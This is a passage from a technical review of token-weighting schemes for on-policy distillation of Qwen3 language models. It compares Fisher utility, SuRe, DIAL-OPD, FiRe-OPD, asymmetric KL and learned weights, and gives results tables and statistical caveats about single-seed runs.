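Whether overconfident tokens should get the most weight depends on the divergence used as the loss. For forward KL, the same derivation gives the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_v (q(v)-p(v))^2/p(v)$, as the score. It is 1.6 at the first prefix in the table and 49 at the second, so the overconfident student now has by far the larger score. In practice the researchers cap the ratio $q/p$ at about 20, which shrinks the difference but keeps the order.

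### Gains over uniform weights

The researchers tested the method with three pairs of Qwen3 models on seven sets of mathematics problems. The scores below are macro averages, which count each set equally. The table includes TIP and TIDE, which treats the two directions of disagreement separately.

| Student and teacher | Uniform weights | TIDE | TIP, top 50% | Fisher weights | Gain over uniform |
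|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 8B | 22.8 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.7B, 14B | 23.9 | 24.5 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B, 30B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 46.15 | 1.35 |

Counting each of the 1,620 problems equally gives similar gains, so the gains do not come from just a few small tests. But each method had only one training run per pair, and the reported error bars reflect only the choice of test problems. With forward KL and the chi-squared score, the macro gains ranged from 1.08 to 2.71 points.

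The lead over TIP is less certain. For the first pair, it is 0.7 points when each problem counts equally, and the confidence interval includes zero. The Fisher derivation may not matter much. Replacing $s$ with the plain squared gradient norm lowered the score on the same measure only from 39.2 to 38.9, although it concentrated the weights far more and gave one token a weight of 96. The next section covers runs with shuffled weights, which test whether the choice of tokens matters.

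One reason for these small differences is that most of the criteria favour the same tokens. Sadagopan and colleagues compared Fisher utility with five other scores at checkpoints from a run with uniform weights: student entropy, KL, gradient norm, Soft-OR and one of TIDE's two scores. From step 61 on, the top half of tokens by any of these five contained at least 98.5% as much Fisher weight as the best possible half. The same held when tokens were chosen by Fisher utility and measured by the other scores. A random half would contain only about 52% as much as the best half.

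Despite this agreement, the selected halves can differ somewhat. About 46% of the tokens hold 95% of the Fisher weight, so two rules can disagree about many unimportant tokens without affecting the measure. So the choice among these criteria hardly matters when a trainer keeps half the tokens. It matters more at 20%, where the criteria agree less. TIP's results fit this pattern, with entropy trailing Soft-OR on the Qwen3 pair by 1.2 points at 50% of the tokens and by 2.4 points at 20%.

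### More weight for surprising tokens

SuRe, the rule by Shao and colleagues, requires only the student's probability for the token it sampled:

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\big).$$

With the usual $\alpha = 1$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 1.1 and one with probability 0.1 gets 1.9. The rule strengthens an existing imbalance, since the gradient of the K2 loss contains the same factor $1-p$.

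SuRe's weight at a prefix, averaged over the tokens the student might sample, is $1 + \alpha(1 - \sum_v p(v)^2)$. For the three prefixes in the table of Fisher weights, the average weights are 1.46, 1.04 and 1.66. The third prefix gets the highest weight even though the student and teacher almost agree there, because the weight does not depend on the teacher.

The results, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, are mixed. They are avg@8 scores, except for MATH-500, which uses avg@4.

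| Test | 1.7B, uniform | 1.7B, SuRe | 4B, uniform | 4B, SuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.17 | 9.58 | 18.75 | 19.58 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.83 | 7.08 | 17.08 | 14.17 |
| AMC 2023 | 39.38 | 43.12 | 56.56 | 58.44 |
| MATH-500 | 66.55 | 67.65 | 79.05 | 79.15 |

The smaller student gained 1.6 points on average, while the larger one's average did not change. More than half of the smaller student's gain came from AMC 2023, where 3.7 points amount to one and a half problems. Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 reduced the gain on that test. Scores on code, instruction following and general knowledge barely changed. Shao and colleagues present SuRe as a way to study how gradients are spread over tokens, and they say their analysis does not determine whether to amplify or reduce the imbalance between tokens.

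### When both probabilities are tiny

The log-probability gap is 2.3 when the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8. It is also 2.3 when the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, although neither model would normally produce that token. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) call a token low-low if both models give it a probability of at most 1%.

The researchers distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student with the sampled-token loss, keeping only the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps. Low-low tokens made up 21% of the selected tokens but half of their total gap. The student barely improved for 350 steps and finished at 25.6 on MATH-500. When they swapped the low-low tokens for those with the next largest gaps, the student reached 38.4. Replacing the same number of tokens at random helped less.

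DIAL-OPD scores tokens in a way that takes the size of the probabilities into account. With $p$ and $q$ now standing for the student's and teacher's probabilities of the sampled token and $d$ for the gap, the score is

$$s_\beta = |d|^{\,1-\beta}\;|q-p|^{\,\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the score is the gap in log probability, and at $\beta = 1$ it is the gap in probability. The two tokens with a log gap of 2.3 tie at $\beta = 0$. They score 1.29 and 0.05 at $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.72 and 0.0009 at $\beta = 1$. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each answer and trains on them with the ordinary loss.

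Values of $\beta$ well above 1 create the opposite problem. Suppose the student gives a token probability 0.9 and the teacher gives it one in a million, so the student is confidently and seriously wrong. The score is 0.9 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.06 at $\beta = 2$. In the experiments, values close to 1 worked best.

With 40% of tokens and $\beta = 1$, the smallest student averaged 24.7 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 19.4 for the standard loss on all tokens. PowerOPD, which bounds the signal and keeps every token, scored 23.8. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from limiting the effect of low-low tokens, by either selection or a bounded loss.

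Zhao and colleagues also argue that a small student lacks the capacity to learn from every token. They base this on a preliminary experiment in which training on a random 80% of tokens scored 38.4 on MATH-500 and training on all tokens scored 30.2. Random subsets of 40% to 90% all beat the full set. But dropping tokens at random leaves the expected gradient the same and only adds noise. All these comparisons also use the same baseline run, which may have gone badly. The advantage did not recur in the paper's main experiments, where the standard loss scored 35.9 on MATH-500 and training on a random 40% of tokens scored 33.7.

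Fisher utility avoids the problem because it averages over the student's distribution. A token with a student probability of 0.0001 and a log gap of 2.3 adds only about 0.0005 to the variance. Low-low tokens cause trouble when a rule uses only the gap of the token the student sampled. This may be why TIP, whose KL is also an average over the vocabulary, did well with a loss that averages the same way. In the DIAL-OPD experiments, which used the sampled-token loss, TIP with 40% of tokens scored 18.8, slightly below training on all tokens.

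### Selecting tokens or weighting them

Dropping tokens saves memory, unlike methods that keep every token. In the TIP experiments, keeping half the tokens cut peak memory for the Qwen3 pair from 72 to 38 gigabytes. The drawback is that two tokens with nearly the same score can be treated very differently, because one just below the cutoff gets no weight while one just above it gets full weight.

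Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Filter, Then Reweight*, argue for selecting whole answers but only weighting the tokens within them. Their method, FiRe-OPD, discards the 20% of rollouts to which the teacher assigns the lowest average log probability. In the remaining rollouts, a token has the weight

$$w_t = \left(2 - \frac{H^T_t}{H^T_{\max}}\right)\left(1 + \frac{H^S_t}{H^S_{\max}}\right),$$

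where $H^T_t$ and $H^S_t$ are the teacher's and the student's entropies and the maxima are over the batch. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within each rollout. A token gets the most weight where the teacher is confident and the student is not.

If both maxima are 4 nats, a token where both models have an entropy of 0.1 nats gets a weight of 2.02 before rescaling. Raising the student's entropy to 2 nats increases the weight modestly, to 2.96. The weight includes no measure of disagreement, so tokens where the student is overconfident get no extra weight, although a large gap between the models still produces a large signal.

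The researchers distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student and averaged the scores on eight sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 58.70 |
| Token weights only | 58.99 |
| Discarding rollouts only | 59.30 |
| TIP | 59.86 |
| FiRe-OPD (both) | 60.83 |

Li and colleagues conclude that soft weights work better than hard selection of tokens. The table does not support this, since soft weights alone scored lower than TIP, which selects tokens. FiRe-OPD is ahead only when it also discards rollouts. Oddly, the two parts add 0.3 and 0.6 points separately but 2.1 together, which could be a real interaction or variation between runs.

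The paper's largest reported gain, 18.8 points on Minerva Math with two teachers, is probably a labelling error, because the student's score of 67.3 looks like a score from another test, OlympiadBench. On Minerva Math, it would be 20 points above the teacher's score. In the experiment with one large teacher, every distilled student scored about 43 on Minerva Math and about 70 on OlympiadBench.

Sadagopan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used the same score to weight tokens and to select them. With each problem counted equally, continuous Fisher weights reached 39.2, and keeping the top half of tokens with equal weights reached 38.4. The difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.087$). Any advantage of continuous weights is small, and someone training with limited memory might reasonably keep only the top half of tokens instead.

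### Positive and negative gaps

The sign of the gap also matters. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) points out that large positive gaps are rare, because the student seldom samples tokens to which it assigns low probability. At any prefix, the chance of drawing a token with a gap of $a$ or more is at most $e^{-a}$, or 0.7% for a gap of 5, but no such limit applies to negative gaps.

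A negative gap also carries little information about what the student should have written. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong token, 0.001 to the right one and 0.099 to all others combined, while the teacher assigns them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If the student samples the wrong token, the gap is −2.9. The update lowers that token's logit and raises the rest in proportion to the student's probabilities, so the right token's logit gets a push of 0.003 while the others share 0.29. Computing reverse KL over the full vocabulary would raise the right token's push only to 0.009. Under forward KL, the push is the teacher's probability minus the student's, or about 0.9.

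*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the standard loss only for tokens with positive gaps. Where the gap is zero or negative, it uses forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens instead. It includes zero gaps because the teacher and student can agree on the sampled token and still disagree about the alternatives.

The experiments started from base models first trained on worked solutions for 1,000 or 3,000 steps. The table gives mean accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

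| Student | Before distillation | Standard | Forward KL everywhere | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 1,000 steps | 36.5 | 34.8 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| 8B, 3,000 steps | 45.9 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| 4B, 3,000 steps | 41.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.2 |

Standard distillation made the least prepared student worse, as one would expect if the right tokens were often ones it rarely sampled. For that student, using forward KL at every token accounts for 6.1 of the 8.3 points gained over the standard loss. For the other two students, nearly all of the gain depends on treating the signs differently.

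The benefit does not come only from the largest errors. Applying forward KL only where the teacher's probability was at least 0.2 lower than the student's, which affected fewer than 10% of tokens, helped, but less than applying it only where the gap was close to zero. Restricting it to negative gaps in wrong answers also lost part of the benefit.

The change of loss may not fully explain the method's stability, because the published formula also divides the forward KL by 32. If the code does the same, a token with a student probability of 0.6 and a teacher probability of 0.3 gets a push of 0.009 instead of 0.28. The method would then learn mainly from tokens with positive gaps, and part of its stability would come from giving other tokens much less weight.

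*Mismatch Matters* (2026) introduced TIDE, which also separates the two directions of disagreement. It replaces the raw log ratio with a bounded signal for tokens that the teacher strongly rejects, and uses a separate rule for tokens that the student underrates. In the comparison by Sadagopan and colleagues, TIDE scored highest for the 4-billion-parameter student but barely improved on uniform weights for the 1.7-billion-parameter student with the 8-billion-parameter teacher.

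## How much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens

Rules based on student entropy, disagreement and Fisher utility have all beaten uniform weights in some comparison. A win like this has four possible explanations, each with its own control: the rule favoured the right tokens, it changed the step size, uneven weights help regardless of which tokens they favour, or the run was lucky.

| Possible reason for the gain | Control |
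|---|---|
| The rule favoured the right tokens | Assign the same set of weights to tokens at random |
| The step size changed | Rescale the weights to average 1, or match gradient norms |
| Uneven weights help in themselves | Compare the shuffled run with a uniform one |
| Chance | Train both versions again with new random seeds |

### The error of a score on 30 problems

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$. On a test with $n$ problems, the avg@k score has a standard error of

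$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{nk}}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The value of $v$ is at most 0.25, when the model solves every problem half the time. It is lower if the model always solves some problems and never solves others. With $v = 0.1$ and 30 problems, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per problem | One score | Difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
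| 8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance. With eight answers per problem, that is almost six points on a single AIME set.

A weighting rule may help on some problems and hurt on others, so sampling more answers does not make up for having only 30 problems. If the rule's true effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, the average effect on 30 of them has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{30} = 2.7$ points, however many answers the researchers sample. The error of a single score is larger. Sadagopan and colleagues resampled the AIME 2024 problems and found a standard error of 7.4 points for their 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 30.6. For scores pooled over all 1,620 of their problems, the standard error was about one point.

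These errors are for a single trained model. Training again with another seed produces a different model, and few studies of token weights measure how different it is. Sadagopan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and Lafuente-Mercado used a single training seed, while Cao and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three. If the standard deviation of scores between runs and the true gain are both one point, a study needs about 16 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

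### Shuffled and reversed weights

Shao and colleagues ran an unusually full set of controls on SuRe, which gives more weight to tokens to which the student assigned low probability. All runs used the 1.7-billion-parameter student and the same training seed. The last column is the unweighted average of the four tests.

| Weights | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
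| Uniform | 66.55 | 39.38 | 9.17 | 5.83 | 30.23 |
| Original SuRe | 67.65 | 43.12 | 9.58 | 7.08 | 31.86 |
| SuRe, rescaled to average 1 | 69.20 | 41.88 | 10.00 | 4.58 | 31.42 |
| Rescaled and shuffled | 67.95 | 38.44 | 10.00 | 5.83 | 30.56 |
| Rescaled and reversed | 67.00 | – | – | – | – |
| SuRe only where the teacher favours the token, rescaled | 68.40 | 39.38 | 9.58 | 4.17 | 30.38 |

The original SuRe weights average more than 1, which makes the gradient larger. The rescaled version did even better on MATH-500, so the gain there does not depend on a larger average weight. But rescaling does not fully control for step size, because SuRe gives more weight to tokens that already have large gradients.

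On MATH-500, the rescaled weights gained 2.65 points over uniform ones, and shuffling them reduced the gain to 1.40 points. The gap between avg@4 and pass@4 on this test suggests that $v$ is about 0.08, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for a difference between two runs. The full gain is well outside that error, but the 1.40 points left after shuffling and the 1.25 points lost are each small enough that they could be noise.

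With a second seed, uniform weights scored 66.40 on MATH-500 and original SuRe scored 67.50, the same 1.10-point difference as with the first seed. This is some reassurance about original SuRe, but the exact match is partly luck, because random variation in the sampled answers alone would usually move each score by more than 0.15 points. The rescaled, shuffled and reversed rules each had only one run.

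The corresponding experiment with Fisher Utility Weighting used more test problems. Sadagopan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each batch, which lowered the pooled score from 39.17 to 38.15. The 1.02-point drop has a 95% interval of 0.11 to 1.92 ($p = 0.028$), so the choice of test problems probably does not explain it. But Fisher weights had gained 4.6 points over uniform weights on the same measure, and about 3.6 of those points remained when the weights were assigned to random tokens.

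In both studies, a large part of the gain remains when the weights are assigned to tokens at random, about half for SuRe on MATH-500 and nearly four fifths for Fisher weights. SuRe's share is lower when its smaller tests are included. Shuffled weights kept only 0.3 of the 1.2 points gained on average across all four tests, and they scored below uniform weights on AMC 2023. The two studies agree more closely on the gain from putting the weights on the intended tokens, which is 0.9 points on average for SuRe and 1.0 for Fisher weights.

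### Why random weights might help

The gain from shuffled weights is surprising. If the weights average 1 and are assigned to tokens at random, each token's expected weight is 1, so the expected update is the same as under uniform weighting. Shuffling only adds noise. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, it multiplies their variance by the average squared weight. SuRe's weights lie between 1 and 2 before rescaling, so this factor cannot exceed 1.125. Fisher weights are far more uneven: in Sadagopan and colleagues' measurements, 7.7% of tokens received half of the total weight, which makes the factor at least 3.5.

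The uniform runs may have scored low by chance, as may have happened in the preliminary DIAL-OPD experiment. But one bad run does not obviously explain the result for Fisher weights, because the uniform run also had the lowest pooled score of the four methods with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, at 35.5 compared with 40.2 for Fisher weights. That comparison did not include a run with shuffled weights.

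The noise may also have helped by acting like a lower learning rate. Under Adam, noise that inflates the gradient shrinks the systematic part of each step. This would help if the learning rate was too high for uniform weights, which a run with uniform weights and a lower learning rate would test. This explanation is unlikely to account for SuRe's result, because SuRe's shuffled weights add so little noise.

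In Le and colleagues' puzzle experiments, random weights barely raised accuracy, while the intended weights raised it a great deal. Random weights did help in the two distillation studies, but we can't tell from the existing runs why.

### Learning from a teacher that is often wrong

If the choice of tokens matters less than expected, the quality of the teacher's signal might also matter less. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with extended thinking off. For each of 500 problems, they took one correct and one wrong answer from the student and examined the tokens of the final result, which a checker can judge. They called a signal noisy if the teacher disfavoured a correct result or favoured a wrong one.

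The 4-billion-parameter teacher disfavoured 20.4% of the correct results and favoured 40.8% of the wrong ones, an overall noise rate of 30.6%. The noise rate was 34.7% for a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. The largest teacher disfavoured 97.8% of correct results and 96.6% of wrong ones, so the sign of its signal was almost unrelated to correctness.

Ding and Zhang then trained the student on all rollouts, on noisy rollouts only, and on rollouts without noise. All three runs reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024 after a similar number of steps. The scores average only four samples per problem (avg@4), so this comparison could have missed a real difference of several points.

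The definition of noise also limits the result, because it covers only a few tokens at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. The guidance on the earlier reasoning could be equally good in both groups. The log-probability gap also averages to minus the reverse KL at every prefix, so a teacher very unlike the student gives most of what the student writes a lower probability than the student does. A negative gap at a correct result may only mean that the teacher was more likely to phrase it differently or keep checking.

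*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity without relying on final-answer tokens. Each student was paired with two teachers, one trained with the same recipe as the student and one that had received further training. With either teacher, training on problems that both teachers got wrong worked about as well as training on problems that both got right. The further-trained teacher improved the student even when the teacher could not solve any of the training problems, while the same-recipe teacher did not help even when it solved all of them.

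### A fixed penalty in place of a teacher

Ding and Zhang next removed the teacher. They trained only on the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probabilities, each with an advantage of −0.5. AIME 2024 accuracy rose about as much as it had with the teacher's signals. When they instead gave the same tokens an advantage of +0.2, the model was producing nearly random text within 40 steps.

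The earlier formula for token-dependent weights explains both results. A constant advantage has no expected effect if every token has the same weight. Here the unlikely tokens have a weight of 1 and the others 0. In the example where two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and only the second falls in the selected group, the expected push on the likely token's logit is

$$0.09 \times (0 - 1) \times (-0.5) = +0.045.$$

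The model assigns even more probability to what it already considered likely. With an advantage of +0.2, the push is −0.018, so unlikely tokens steadily become more likely. This method's only learning signal is the bias that token-dependent weights introduce.

The researchers then let the penalty grow with the student's entropy, from −0.5 at the least uncertain of the selected tokens in each answer to −1 at the most uncertain. This version, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), reached 50.0 on AIME 2024 (avg@4), compared with 35.1 for standard distillation. Reversing the scale did slightly worse than a fixed penalty and made training unstable. But if most of the selected tokens are nearer the bottom of the entropy range than the top, reversing the scale also raises the average penalty. Testing a reversed scale with the same average penalty as OPSA would show whether it matters which tokens get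 the larger penalties.

The table gives the mean of avg@32 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| Standard distillation | 22.2 | – |
| GRPO | 24.8 | – |
| OPSA | 35.8 | 40.7 |

With its thinking mode on, the untrained model scores almost as well as the OPSA-trained model does with thinking mode off. OPSA increased the average length of the model's AIME 2024 answers from about 4,500 tokens to 23,200. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the model returning to long reasoning that it could already do. When Ding and Zhang excluded positions where a word such as "wait" or "however" was among the student's five most likely tokens, most of the growth in length and accuracy disappeared.

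A gain over the untrained student is therefore poor evidence that the teacher's advice was good. If a student improves mainly because it becomes more certain and writes longer answers, weighting tokens by the reliability of the teacher's advice adds little. A convincing test of such weighting needs a student that cannot improve without the teacher's knowledge. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that OPSA may do little for heavily trained models that are already very certain.

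The experiments also do not address systematic harm, such as the errors from mismatched tokens in Fu and colleagues' experiments and the loss of self-checking in Kim and colleagues'. Positions can also differ in importance even when training is insensitive to wrong final results. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced the student's token with the teacher's where the two disagreed during generation. Repeated replacements raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. At similar numbers of replacements, choosing positions by measures of disagreement such as KL gave accuracy 15 to 18 points higher than choosing them at random. This effect of position is much larger than any weighting rule has shown, although correcting a token during generation is different from giving it more weight in training.

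### Learning weights from validation loss

All the rules so far fix in advance how a token's features determine its weight. A trainer can instead try an update, measure whether the student improved, and adjust the weights accordingly. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s distillation loss, and let $\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_t w_t g_t$ be the parameters after a trial step of size $\eta$. For a loss $L$ measured on separate examples, the chain rule gives

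$$\frac{\partial L(\theta')}{\partial w_t} = -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L(\theta'),\, g_t \big\rangle.$$

A token should therefore get more weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of $L$, because a step against the token's gradient then also reduces $L$.

*MetaOPD* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this derivative to train a small network that assigns the weights. The network's 74 inputs include the entropies of both models, the log-probability gap and the token's position. At each step, the method makes a trial update to the student, measures how well the student then predicts written reference solutions, and uses the result to improve the network. It then discards the trial update and updates the student with the new weights. The weights average 1 within each answer and stay between 0.6 and 1.67.

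Averaged over six mathematics tests (avg@8), a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 27.3, compared with 25.1 for uniform weights and 26.2 for TIP. A 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 18.0, compared with 16.0 for uniform weights and 17.1 for TIP. All methods had the same number of updates, but training the larger student took 88.5 GPU-hours, compared with 45.0 for uniform weights. Each result comes from one training seed.

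A network given only the teacher's entropy scored 26.8, achieving about three quarters of the full gain, while one given only position gained almost nothing. This makes the teacher's entropy look more useful than it did in the tests of EGRSD. But the network learns whether high entropy should raise or lower a weight, so the result does not specifically support the direction EGRSD chose.

Wang and colleagues also compared single updates from the same starting point. Random weights reduced the validation loss about as much as uniform ones, which is consistent with the argument about expected updates, and the learned weights reduced it most. TIP also did about as well as uniform weights in this test, although it gained 1.1 points in full training. Either a single update doesn't reliably predict the result of full training, or TIP's gain was partly due to chance.

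The validation loss is also a questionable target, because lowering it may not improve the answers. Training the student directly on the reference solutions gave an average of only 10.1, and adding that training loss to distillation lowered the average by 0.6 to 4.6 points. The weighting network can do less damage because it only rebalances the teacher's signals within narrow limits.

### Learning weights from reward

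Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, replace the validation loss with the reward from an answer checker. After a trial update, their method (RAD) samples new answers from the temporary student and estimates the gradient of the expected reward $J$. The score and weight of each token are

$$I_t = -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla J(\theta'),\, g_t \big\rangle, \qquad w_t = \operatorname{clip}(c + \gamma I_t,\; c-1,\; c+1),$$

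where $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may move. Starting from $c = 1$ allows weights from 0 to 2. Starting from $c = 0$ allows weights from −1 to 1, and a negative weight reverses the distillation update at that token.

Averaged over six sets of competition problems, RAD scored 6.5 points higher than the best competing method with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.5 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter student. On a set of programming problems, it led by 8.7 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 6.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo student. These gains exceed those of most weighting rules, but RAD also uses information about correct answers that plain distillation lacks.

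Each RAD step requires a trial update, a second batch of answers, a reward gradient and an extra derivative pass to score the tokens. Chen and colleagues compensated for the second batch by comparing 100 RAD updates with 200 updates of the other methods. This equalises the number of generated answers but not the computing time, because RAD also has to compute the extra derivatives. A simpler version, RAD-Simple, skips the trial update and reuses the original answers. It led by 3.55 points with the 4-billion-parameter student, more than RAD did, so the trial update may not be necessary.

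Starting from $c = 0$ changes the teacher's role. Differentiating the method's loss for a freshly sampled token gives $g_t = (1 - d_t)\,h_t$, where $d_t$ is the log-probability gap and $h_t$ the gradient of the token's log-probability. For RAD-Simple, before clipping, the student's update is then proportional to

$$-\sum_t w_t\, g_t \;\propto\; \sum_t (1-d_t)^2\, \big\langle \nabla J(\theta),\, h_t \big\rangle\, h_t.$$

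The factor $(1-d_t)^2$ is never negative, so the reward alone determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. The teacher affects only the size of the change, which is largest for tokens that it strongly disfavours. Clipping limits the size of the change but does not reverse its direction. Chen and colleagues found that starting from zero made learning slower than starting from 1 but could lead to better final accuracy.
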